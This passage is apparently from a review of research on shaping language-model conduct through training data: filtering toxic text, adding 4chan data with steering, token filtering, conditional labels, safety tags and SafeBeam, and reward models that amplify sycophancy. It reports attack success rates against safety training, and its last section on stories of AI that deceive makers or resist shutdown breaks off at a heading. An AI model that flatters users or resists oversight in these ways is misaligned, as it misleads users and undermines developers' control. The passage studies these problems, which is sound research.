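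Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to spurious correlations in the labelled comments, meaning features that often accompany the label "toxic" without being the reason for it. Some arise because crowd workers who don't know African American English misjudge it as rude. Others arise because abusers target minorities, so the names of minorities appear often in abusive comments and a classifier learns to treat the names as a sign of abuse. The researchers took this explanation from earlier studies of such datasets and did not test it by correcting the labels and retraining.

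Welbl and colleagues had their unfiltered model continue tweets in both dialects. By the classifier's scores, the model produced something toxic for 72% of the African American English tweets and 59% of the others. Human raters gave the two sets nearly the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. They rated only 100 samples for each, so they could have missed a modest difference. Still, the gap in the classifier's scores looks mostly like the classifier's own bias.

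The damage may also be larger than it appears from the loss figures. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output lets each text through with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the text's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). If a filter rejected 99 out of 100 texts about actresses, the loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.046, which is hard to notice, yet the model would almost never mention an actress. The proof covers only output filters, but the researchers think similar concerns apply to filtered training data. A large gap in loss is therefore good evidence that a group has been harmed, but a group may be harmed even when the gap is small.

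### Less abuse, and less ability to recognise it

An agent that moderates a forum, or that has to notice when someone is bullying a user, needs to recognise abuse as well as avoid producing it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the two abilities separately in a study of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They filtered the training text using the same Perspective scores with milder thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3. To test recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples of hateful or offensive text and then had it classify new examples.

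The more toxic text Longpre and colleagues deleted, the less of it their models wrote, but the worse the models were at recognising it. Accuracy on unrelated questions also dropped, by 2.7% on average at the strictest threshold, which deleted 39% of the pages. They point out that the smaller training set could explain this drop, but their other results suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. Removing the 8% of pages with the *lowest* toxicity scores improved question answering by 1.7%, and the resulting model was the best at recognising toxicity on every test.

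The filtered models were still worse at recognising abuse even though every model was trained on labelled examples of it after the filtering, so those examples did not fully make up for the deleted pages. Welbl and colleagues had found a similar effect two years earlier. They trained a toxicity classifier on their models' internal representations, and its F1 score (a common accuracy measure, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.78 to 0.73 with the strictest filter.

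Developers more often filter for quality, keeping pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and selected websites. Longpre and colleagues found that such a filter made models better at answering questions and recognising toxicity, but also made them write more toxic text. Books partly explain this, since they are well written but contain a lot of swearing and sex. When the researchers removed books from another collection, the Pile, toxic writing fell by 6.2% and recognition of toxicity by 1.3%, although books made up only 7% of the text. Books can't be the whole explanation, because deleting the highest-quality pages also increased toxic writing.

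### Adding abuse on purpose

These results led some researchers to try the opposite of filtering. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that developers should judge training data by how a model behaves after all later treatment, since few people use a model straight from next-word training. They suspected that a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity would be easier to correct.

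The argument relies on a picture of how models store concepts. At each word, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap, and pushing the state along one direction then shifts other concepts as well. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

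Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Here each v is a direction of length 1, so the overlap is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones. Suppose three concepts lie in a plane. If they are spread evenly, each pair overlaps by 0.5. If two of them are only 20 degrees apart, they overlap by 0.94, and suppressing one without suppressing the other is nearly impossible. The third can then overlap each of them by only 0.17.

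The researchers first tested the idea in a toy model with four dimensions and twelve short patterns to learn. When they made one group of patterns rare in the training data, those patterns became highly entangled. As they added more examples of these patterns, the entanglement fell towards the level of the others. By analogy, a model trained on carefully cleaned text may store toxicity in nearly the same direction as something harmless and common.

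They then trained a series of language models with about one billion parameters, training each version twice. Every model got the same amount of C4, and all but the first also got posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, in shares rising from 5% to 25%. To reduce toxicity after training, the researchers first fitted simple classifiers, called linear probes, to many small components of each model to find which ones best separated toxic from harmless text. While the model generated text, they shifted the activity of the best 30 components away from toxicity. This method, called steering, leaves the trained model itself unchanged.

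Without steering, toxicity rose with the share of 4chan data, at least up to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell as the share grew to 10%, then rose again but stayed below that of the clean model with steering. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model on two sets of prompts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on general web text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen prompts: clean | ToxiGen prompts: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
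|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Weak steering gives the most convincing result, making the 10% model less than half as toxic as the clean one on ToxiGen with nearly the same loss. At higher strengths the comparison is less favourable than it first appears, because the same steering raises the 10% model's loss more. With medium steering, its loss is 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. At those settings, the 10% model is much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Strong steering brings its toxicity on ToxiGen close to zero but raises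 its perplexity by more than 80%, so few people would want to use it.

The 10% model also ended up less toxic than the clean model when Li and colleagues trained both with direct preference optimization, a common method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The 10% model scored 13.0 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, and the clean model scored 29.7. Training the models to imitate good answers left a much smaller gap, with scores of 25.8 and 28.0. The steered 10% model was also somewhat better at resisting prompts built to extract harmful answers, which succeeded 38.5% of the time, against 46% for the steered clean model. Without steering, these prompts succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

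The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The probes were more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one, but by only about one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues emphasize the increase in highly accurate components, since steering uses only the most accurate ones. A clearer representation of toxicity can't be the only factor, because the models' ability to detect toxicity kept improving as the share of 4chan data rose, yet steering worked best at 10%. Presumably a larger share also strengthens the model's tendency to produce toxic text, which steering has to overcome.

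The experiments by Li and colleagues are too limited to settle whether developers should filter toxic text, although the researchers claim to have done so. They trained models of one small size on at most 26 billion tokens, used one source of abuse, and measured toxicity with the Perspective classifier. They say that others should find the right share of toxic text by experiment. The 4chan models also trained on more text in total, because the amount of clean text stayed fixed. The improvement depends on later steering, so anyone who obtains the model and switches off the steering has a more abusive model than filtering would have produced.

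### Knowledge and propensity

*Deep Ignorance* reports a filtering success that seems to contradict all this. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons, especially after release, when anyone can train it further. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, more than 20 times as much text as Li and colleagues used.

Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". Any document with at least two of these terms then goes to a classifier, which determines whether to delete it. In the strongest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document the first stage flagged, about 8% of the main training data. They tested the models with questions about dual-use biology. Picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they removed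 questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

The filtered models did poorly on these questions and showed no noticeable loss on unrelated ones. Even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, they had not caught up with the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training lasted less than a tenth as long, and one of them, circuit breaking, quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on harmless Wikipedia text.

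O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what the filter removes. *Knowledge*, in their sense, is precise and comes from a small share of documents. A model that never trained on the steps of a laboratory procedure can't easily reconstruct them. A *propensity* is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, and it doesn't require precise knowledge. They hypothesize that filtering can durably remove knowledge but not propensities.

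Other results fit the hypothesis. The strictest filter in Welbl and colleagues' study deleted nearly four fifths of the pages, and the model trained on the rest still produced abuse, which can be written in ordinary words. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for general harmfulness. Those models did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered text, and a handful of bad examples in the prompt could make them behave badly.

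However, the comparison is indirect, because the toxicity studies used smaller models than the biology study, with different filters and attacks, and none of them filtered both kinds of text from the same model. O'Brien and colleagues present the idea as speculation, and it deserves a direct test.

Many vices also combine knowledge with propensity. A swindler must be willing to deceive and, for more elaborate frauds, must know how. If the hypothesis is right, filtering could make an agent bad at forging an invoice but leave it just as willing to lie about one. Filtering also doesn't stop an agent from using what it reads later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Similarly, an agent that joins an abusive conversation would find examples of abuse in the other messages.

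### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, they tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology.

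They handled the medical tokens in two ways. *Removal* replaces each token with a blank marker. *Loss masking* leaves the tokens in the text but does not reward the model for predicting them, so the model still uses them as context for the words that follow without learning to write them.

Filtering tokens harmed the models' biology ability less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. Token filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with tokens removed, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The models trained on token-filtered text gave fluent nonsense or repeated themselves when asked common health questions.

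Rathi and Radford then tested whether a model can learn to handle a subject it knows almost nothing about. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer other ones. The model trained with removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the other questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly and refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

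Filtered models recognise toxicity less well, but models trained without medical words can separate medicine from everything else almost as well as an unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford explain that recognising medicine only requires these models to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is harder to recognise because most of the words in an insult also appear in harmless text. They checked this explanation by having classifiers built on the models separate two medical subjects, neurology and infectious disease. The models trained without medical words struggled, because they had learned roughly what counts as medicine but few of the distinctions within it.

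Rathi and Radford nevertheless expect their results to extend to filtering for character traits and filtering stories about misbehaving AI. Their own explanation gives a reason to doubt this for character traits. Kindness and cruelty share most of their vocabulary, so a model could not rely on unfamiliar words to tell them apart.

### Whether a norm against abuse needs examples of abuse

A *norm against abuse* could require only that an agent not abuse anyone. A fuller version would also require the agent to recognise abuse and respond to it, for instance by taking the victim's side or apologising after hurting someone.

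An agent could probably learn the least demanding version from polite text alone, by imitating polite people. None of these experiments tested this fully, because even the strictest filter left some abuse in the training text. They do show that the politeness of a model trained on filtered text is fragile, since it still produced toxic continuations when given toxic openings.

Models do seem to recognise toxic text better after training on examples of it. Longpre and colleagues found that this ability was weaker after filtering and strongest when toxic text made up a larger share of the data, and Li and colleagues found that it improved steadily as they added more text from 4chan. Neither result proves that a model needs to train on large amounts of raw abuse. Models trained on filtered data could still learn to recognise much of it from labelled examples, though less well.

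Responses to abuse are most at risk from filtering, and these studies did not measure them. People who object to an insult often repeat it, and an apology often describes the offence. A filter that deletes the whole document therefore removes the objection or apology too, as with the broken camera in *Goofus & Gallant*. In principle, loss masking could leave an insult in the text and train the model only on the reply, so that the model learns how a decent person answers an insult without being trained to produce insults. Rathi and Radford tested the method only on medicine, so whether it would work for conduct is an open question.

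Another option is to rewrite harmful text so that it describes abuse instead of reproducing it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite harmful web pages to explain what is wrong with them, and turn some of the worst into polite refusals or moral lessons. Together with filtering and labels on unsafe passages, this cut the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%. Because this is a combined result, it doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed. The model also refused somewhat more harmless requests.

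One of their examples suggests what rewriting can lose. The original page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version opens with a child asking a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent explains that some people long ago did "very hurtful things". This opening teaches a clear lesson but leaves out the place, the date and the souvenir trade. The trade shows how a whole community can treat an atrocity as normal, and a person with a strong norm against abuse ought to know that.

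Maini and colleagues' method also still uses examples of abuse. The language model that rewrote the pages had itself learned from human text, and it read each harmful page before rewriting it. The Perspective classifier likewise learned from comments that people had labelled toxic. In all of these experiments, another system had to learn what abuse looks like before the training data could be filtered or rewritten, and its mistakes, such as treating the word "gay" as an insult, carried over into that data.

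## Training on approval labels instead of deleting text

Conditional training is meant to avoid the side effects of deletion. The model still learns from every sentence, but the developer asks it only for text with the good label. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with plain training, filtering and three other methods. The models were very small even for 2023, so the numbers are out of date, but more recent work on labelling still builds on the study.

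### How a label changes what the model learns

A scoring program first gives each segment of a document, meaning a sentence of prose or a line of code, a number R that is higher for better text. For toxicity, R is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic. Plain training adjusts the model π to raise the log probability it gives each document x:

L_plain(x) = log π(x)

Filtering does the same, except that a document with a low average score counts for nothing:

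L_filter(x) = log π(x) if the average of R over x is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise

Conditional training puts a marker c before each segment. The marker means "good" if R is at least t and "bad" if it is lower, and the model learns to predict markers and text together:

L_cond(x) = log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

When someone uses the model, the software starts the text with the good marker and the model continues from there. The model learns p(text | good) directly, so nobody has to multiply a prior by an approval figure, as in the selection formula. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes alignment in general this way, as Bayesian inference that starts from a pretrained model and conditions it on evidence about what people prefer.

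A perfect learner trained on labelled text and asked for good sentences would write much the same text as one trained only on the good sentences. Any advantage of keeping the bad sentences must therefore come from what else they teach, such as vocabulary, facts and grammar, or from the context they give to good sentences. When a calm objection follows an insult, the insult gets the bad marker and the objection gets the good one, so the model is trained to write a good sentence straight after a bad one. This might preserve some of the responses to abuse that deletion removes, although Korbak and colleagues did not test for it. An objection that repeats the insult would probably get the bad marker too.

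The other three methods also keep all the text. *Unlikelihood training* raises the probability of good segments and lowers the probability of each token in bad ones. *Reward-weighted regression* multiplies each segment's log probability by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score, so that better text has more influence, and β sets how much more. *Advantage-weighted regression* uses a similar weight but first subtracts an estimate of the score from R, so that text has more influence when it scores above the estimate.

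### Three kinds of unwanted text

Each model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Korbak and colleagues chose three things for the models to avoid:

- **Toxicity.** Detoxify, a classifier trained on comments that people had rated, scored sentences from the Pile.
- **Personal information.** A detector counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar items in sentences from the same collection.
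- **Bad Python style.** A checker counted breaches of PEP 8, the language's official style guide, in 1.5 million files of code.

Despite the study's title, its "human preferences" came from these programs, and nobody rated the training text itself.

The toxicity threshold was extremely strict. Going by the settings in the study's appendix, a sentence got the good marker only if Detoxify put its chance of being toxic at about 0.06% or less, so many harmless sentences must have got the bad marker. This is gentler than deletion because the model still learns from those sentences, but it also learns to avoid writing like them when asked for good text. In the wallet example, the model would still learn the blunt warning about the open bag but would seldom produce it.

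To test each model, the researchers had it write 4,096 short texts and scored them with the same programs that had produced the labels, so any mistake in a scoring program affected both the training and the test. They also measured each model's KL divergence from GPT-3, a much more capable model, as a rough indicator of general ability.

### Much less abuse, at a small cost in most abilities

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score by about 92%, from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the score was still falling when training ended. On toxicity, it beat every other method on both this score and closeness to GPT-3. On personal information and Python style, no single method beat it on both measures. Filtering produced the cleanest Python style, but on these two tasks it also moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method.

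The researchers then trained the language models further on GLUE, a set of tests that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | Models trained to avoid toxicity | Models trained to avoid personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
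| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training preserved the abilities that GLUE tests, but it beat filtering by only 0.4 points in one column and 1.1 in the other, with error margins of about half a point to a point. This is weak evidence that labels preserve more ability than deletion does. Results on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, support labels more clearly. Conditional training scored slightly higher than plain training on this test, while filtering lost accuracy.

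Reward-weighted regression did badly on toxicity partly because it barely reduces the weight of toxic text. R runs from −1 to 0 and β was 1, so even a sentence that was certainly toxic had 37% of the weight of a harmless one. In the toxicity runs, both regression methods also used batches 16 times as large as the other methods did, so they updated the model a sixteenth as many times, which may partly explain their low GLUE scores.

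Code was the exception to the good results. On HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short programs and automatic tests check whether they work, conditional training did worse than plain training. Only filtering matched plain training, and only when each model had 100 attempts at a problem. Conditional training also made the models' prose less varied, though the prose was still far from repetitive.

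Korbak and colleagues then attacked the models with prompts that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote to draw out bad text. They scored how bad the target model's responses were and gave InstructGPT the more successful prompts as examples for the next round. After ten rounds on toxicity and personal information, the conditional models' average scores were still as little as a tenth of the plain models'. But the scores kept rising with no clear plateau, so a more persistent attacker would probably have got further.

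The conditional model did better than the plain model on the most effective toxicity prompts listed, but worse on those for personal information, which the averages don't show. The toxicity prompts drew an average score of 0.16 from the conditional model and 0.96 from the plain one. The personal-information prompts drew 0.058 detected items per character from the conditional model and 0.036 from the plain one. Those that worked best on the conditional model were lists of made-up email addresses, which it presumably continued. This does little harm by itself, but it shows that later text can outweigh a good marker at the start if it strongly indicates what comes next.

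These tests measure only abilities and the three targeted faults. None measures whether a model follows commonsense norms such as returning lost property or keeping an agreement, and a model that wrote polite instructions for cheating a neighbour could get an excellent toxicity score.

### Labels from the start and labels added late

Developers usually train a model on plain text first and try to correct its behaviour afterwards. To compare this with using labelled text from the start, Korbak and colleagues took models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training on plain text and switched them to labelled text for the rest.

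Using labels throughout training worked better on every task than introducing them later. On personal information, the model with labels from the start scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for labels in the second half and 0.0023 for labels in the last tenth. When InstructGPT attacked these models, it took ten rounds to push the early-labelled model to the level that a late-labelled one reached after the first.

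The comparison doesn't separate the effect of when the model trained on labels from the effect of how many it trained on, and the researchers attribute the benefit to quantity. The late-labelled models were also at a disadvantage, because adding two new markers to the vocabulary of a half-trained model disrupted it for about the first 100 million tokens, roughly a third of the shorter run. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most common way of correcting a finished model, because they could not get competitive results from it.

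Scoring all the training text takes relatively little compute, because the scoring model can be far smaller than the model being trained. Labelling all of it may not be necessary. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results against toxicity in PaLM 2, a much larger model than theirs, by labelling only a fraction of its text.

### Warning tags inside harmful text

In their 2025 study *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues used labels as well as rewriting harmful web pages. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, about 180 times as much text as Korbak and colleagues used. Their target was also broader than rudeness, and they measured how often a model complied with harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, hacking or violence.

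The researchers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), using two classifiers and keeping the higher score. They preferred to overestimate harm, so some harmless pages ended up in the harmful group. Another model they tried as a scorer was worse. It gave a page about home-made robotic sunglasses a 4 for "potential radiation exposure" because the page joked about the sun.

Pages scoring 1 to 3 became explanations of the harm, and pages scoring 4 or 5 became refusal dialogues, which a language model then turned into moral lessons.

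Korbak and colleagues also label good text, but here the only label is a warning tag for harmful text. The software inserts the tag at random, at about 5% of the positions in harmful text and never in safe text. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, and so in effect becomes its own harm classifier. An ideal model would give the tag a probability of about 5% at each point in a harmful passage and close to zero elsewhere.

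A procedure called SafeBeam uses this classifier while the model writes. Ordinary beam search tracks several unfinished versions of a text, extends each by one token in several ways, and keeps the most probable results. At each step, before selecting the most probable candidates, SafeBeam discards the half with the highest tag probability. It always discards half, even when all the candidates are harmless, and so keeps the other half even when all are harmful.

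Maini and colleagues added the ingredients one at a time to find out what each contributed. They trained each finished model to follow instructions, including some safety training, and then trained it on school mathematics problems. Before the mathematics training, nearly all the models refused almost every harmful request. The mathematics problems contained nothing harmful, but training on them often undid the refusals.

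| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics | Average over nine ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% | – |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| With tags and SafeBeam added | about 8% | – |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model more compliant with harmful requests, which Maini and colleagues attribute to its lack of exposure to harmful patterns. That fits the evidence on toxicity, where filtered models were worse at recognising abuse. In the other rows, each result depends on everything added before it, so moral lessons might have helped more or less if the refusals had not come first.

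Maini and colleagues also tested a model that saw tags only in its final instruction training. About 30% of harmful requests succeeded, and the researchers conclude that labels must be present from the start. The comparison seems uneven. If this model learned from raw web text, as the description suggests, its training also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. Late tags would then have lowered the rate from 38.8% to about 30%, while early tags and SafeBeam lowered it from 20.0% to about 8%. Early tags still look better, but by much less than a direct comparison of 30% with 8% suggests.

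The researchers mention a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests in their introduction, but their test on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful shows no increase. The nine ability tests cover knowledge, mathematics and everyday reasoning about objects and situations. As in the earlier study, none measures whether the model keeps useful norms of conduct.

### When to start the treatment

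Some of the same researchers studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. One model saw the rewritten pages, refusals, moral lessons and tags from the beginning. Others started on safe pages alone and switched to the treated text after 20% or 60% of training, and one never switched.

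The best time to start training on the tags depended on how the model generated text. With SafeBeam, the safest models had usually trained on the tags from the beginning, presumably because SafeBeam relies on an accurate link between the tag and harmful content. With ordinary sampling, which ignores the tag, starting 20% or 60% of the way through training often produced the safest model. The model trained only on safe pages was the least safe before instruction training, which agrees with the earlier result.

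SafeBeam had one exception. When the researchers used an automatic search for character strings that break down a model's refusals, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted much better than the one that started immediately. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply after it has learned the basics of language.

These results qualify but don't overturn the conclusion that labels work best when used throughout training. Even the 60% start left 240 billion tokens of treated text, a far larger share than the final tenth in the 2023 experiment. An earlier start also means more treated text, so the effects of timing and quantity are again hard to separate. Sam and colleagues point out that more treated text did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation.

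Starting the treatment early did not visibly reduce ability. The average over seven tests was 37.2% with treatment from the beginning and 36.1% with safe pages only. The largest difference was on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, where the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%. This gap may have a cause other than missing facts from the deleted pages, because in the 2025 study the safe-only model scored almost as well on TriviaQA as the model trained on raw text (34.6% against 35.2%).

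### Scoring what the model writes

Markers and tags describe existing text. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) also had a stronger model score the learner's own writing during pretraining. The software cuts each document into chunks of 128 tokens. The learner reads the text so far and writes up to 16 versions of the next chunk. The stronger model scores these, and in some variants of the method it also scores the original chunk or a cleaned-up rewrite. Training then makes the best candidate more probable and the worst one less probable.

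A harmful document keeps its harmful beginning, and only the continuation changes. The model therefore trains directly on moving from a bad beginning to an acceptable next passage, which it could not do if the document were filtered out or fully rewritten.

Tan and colleagues at Meta applied this to a 1.4-billion-parameter model that had already completed ordinary pretraining. Its average score on a set of safety tests rose from 76.9 to 91.1, and its average on ability tests rose slightly. More ordinary training on carefully filtered data left the safety average at 77.0. The result is slightly less independent than it looks, because the researchers graded the final model with the same safety question that had guided its training, though they used a different judge.

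One failed variant, trained on single samples of its own writing with no judge, ended up producing strings of words and symbols that were meaningless but safe. A developer who looked only at safety might have been satisfied with it. The successful models avoided this because the judge also scored the quality of their writing.

They also used the method to train for factual accuracy, and the average score on those tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6. Training for either safety or accuracy did not improve the other, so the researchers conclude that a developer who wants both has to reward both.

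### A vice that raters approve of

The main objection to approval scores, which follows from that result, is that they remove only what the judge dislikes, and some vices are pleasant. *Sycophancy*, for example, is the habit of telling people what they want to hear, including agreeing with false beliefs. Sycophantic replies contain no slurs or threats, so a toxicity classifier is unlikely to give them a low score.

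Such a classifier can even make sycophancy more common, just as removing killing made the agent facing a guard lie more often. Suppose that when a user makes a mistake, a model agrees 40% of the time, corrects the mistake politely 40% of the time and corrects it bluntly 20% of the time. If the classifier labels the blunt corrections bad and the model then writes only text labelled good, it will agree 50% of the time.

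The effect is more direct when the score comes from people's preferences between replies. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering replies more highly, and the same preference appears in the data that developers use for training. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Sharma and colleagues showed that raters in an Anthropic preference dataset were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

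Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on approval makes this worse. (Itai Shapira, the first of the three, is a different researcher from the Shapira who compared models on bargaining games.) They start from the exp(r/β) formula for preference training that appeared with the wallet example. Here r comes from a *reward model*, which learns from raters' choices to predict how much they will like a reply. For a user who states something false, the change in the chance of agreement is

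change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the original chance of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over replies that agree, m₀ is the average over replies that correct the user, and Z is the average over all replies. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the original model agrees 30% of the time, m₁ is 2 and m₀ is 1. Then Z is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3, the change is about 16 percentage points, and the trained model agrees 46% of the time. If all agreeing replies earn the same reward, and all correcting replies do too, halving β squares both averages and raises agreement to 63%, so stronger training for approval produces more flattery. If the original model almost always agrees or almost always corrects, p(1 − p) is close to zero and a moderate preference for agreement changes little.

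If the raters behind such a reward model prefer replies that support whatever the user believes, a model trained with it may agree with people who hold opposite views, even if the raters favour neither side. The strength of the raters' preferences matters as well as how often they choose agreement. A few pairs in which they overwhelmingly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer the flattery.

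To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions where the user either suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer and asked "Are you sure?". For each question, they generated 64 replies that gave in to the user and 64 that stayed correct, then scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that gave in had the higher average reward.

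They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Considering more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. Approval is therefore a useful signal for most of these questions but a harmful one for a large minority. In their test of a model trained with such rewards, the harmful effect was apparently larger, since the model was more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

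These experiments use factual questions with known answers, and they don't test conditional training. But a reward model can score text for good and bad labels as easily as a toxicity classifier can. It would tend to score false agreement above correction on those questions, so a model trained on its labels would learn to flatter when asked for good text.

### Raters, penalties, principles and several scores

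Shapira and colleagues note that the person who writes a question often also rates the answers, and so may reward a reply for repeating their own mistake. They conjecture that having someone else rate the answers would make models less sycophantic, but they haven't tested this. Using separate raters also wouldn't eliminate sycophancy, because a rater who doesn't share the user's mistake may still prefer the kinder reply.

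A more mechanical option is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest change that stops training from increasing agreement is a penalty of β · ln(m₁/m₀), when this value is positive. In the invented case above, with β = 1, the penalty is 0.69 and agreement returns to 30%. The penalty therefore removes only the flattery added by training on approval, not the flattery the model learned from human text.

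The penalty also requires a program that can detect agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false, since otherwise training would discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right. Agreement is hard to detect, because a reply can support a belief by what it leaves out, and a model under strong training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which such a penalty reduced sycophancy, but they leave open how much useful behaviour it suppresses. It could discourage supportive answers to people who are grieving, for example, because these have much in common with flattery.

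To avoid relying on what raters happen to enjoy, a developer can write down principles, such as that the model should correct a user's factual errors, and have another model judge replies against them. Shapira and colleagues regard their results as support for this approach. Developers already use written principles in some form. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a second copy of a model on data aimed at the principles it should follow, then combining what it learned with the skills of a copy trained for ability. Beam's developers also filtered sexual content and personal information out of the pretraining text, so principles and deletion can be used together. The weakness is that the judging model has usually had preference training of its own, so it may interpret a rule about honesty with the same leniency towards flattery as raters.

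Using several scores deals with the problem more directly. A developer could label text separately for politeness, accuracy and agreement, then ask for polite, accurate text that does not simply agree. Tan and colleagues' results suggest this is necessary, since achieving either of their two goals did not automatically achieve the other. More labels also bring more labelling errors. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering can still work with noisy labels if the training run is large enough, but it is unclear whether the same holds for approval labels.

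Each additional score also comes from a separate judge with its own blind spots. Tan and colleagues told their accuracy judge to assume that the human-written continuation is accurate, though it may also use general knowledge. If the human writer flattered the reader with a false claim and the judge missed the error, a model that repeated the claim would lose no points for accuracy.

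## Adding stories of well-behaved AI to the training data

Filters, labels and rewards separate the human conduct a model should copy from the conduct it should not. A newer approach changes what the training data contains about AI systems and leaves most of the text about human conduct alone. When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", a language model continues with what an AI would probably do next. It has learned what AIs do from novels, film summaries, news reports and essays on the dangers of AI.

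Many of those texts describe an AI that deceives its makers or resists being switched off. A model that learned this pattern might reproduce it when told that it is an AI, so warnings about bad AI could contribute to the behaviour they describe. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where *misalignment* means conduct that goes against what a system's developers and users want.

The wallet on the bus shows how this differs from copying people. A model's prediction of what the finder will do depends on who the finder is, written p(action | role). The model can draw on a great deal of writing about passengers, but for a cleaning robot it has to rely mostly on stories about robots. If a developer adds documents in which robots hand wallets to the driver, the prediction for the robot changes, while the prediction for the passenger may stay the same. The model can still predict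 what a thief would do, but it has better examples for its own role.

An assistant's behavior seems to depend on stories about similar people as well as stories about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters. The resulting assistants picked up traits from characters they resembled, including arbitrary quirks such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger.

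### Four models with different reading about AI

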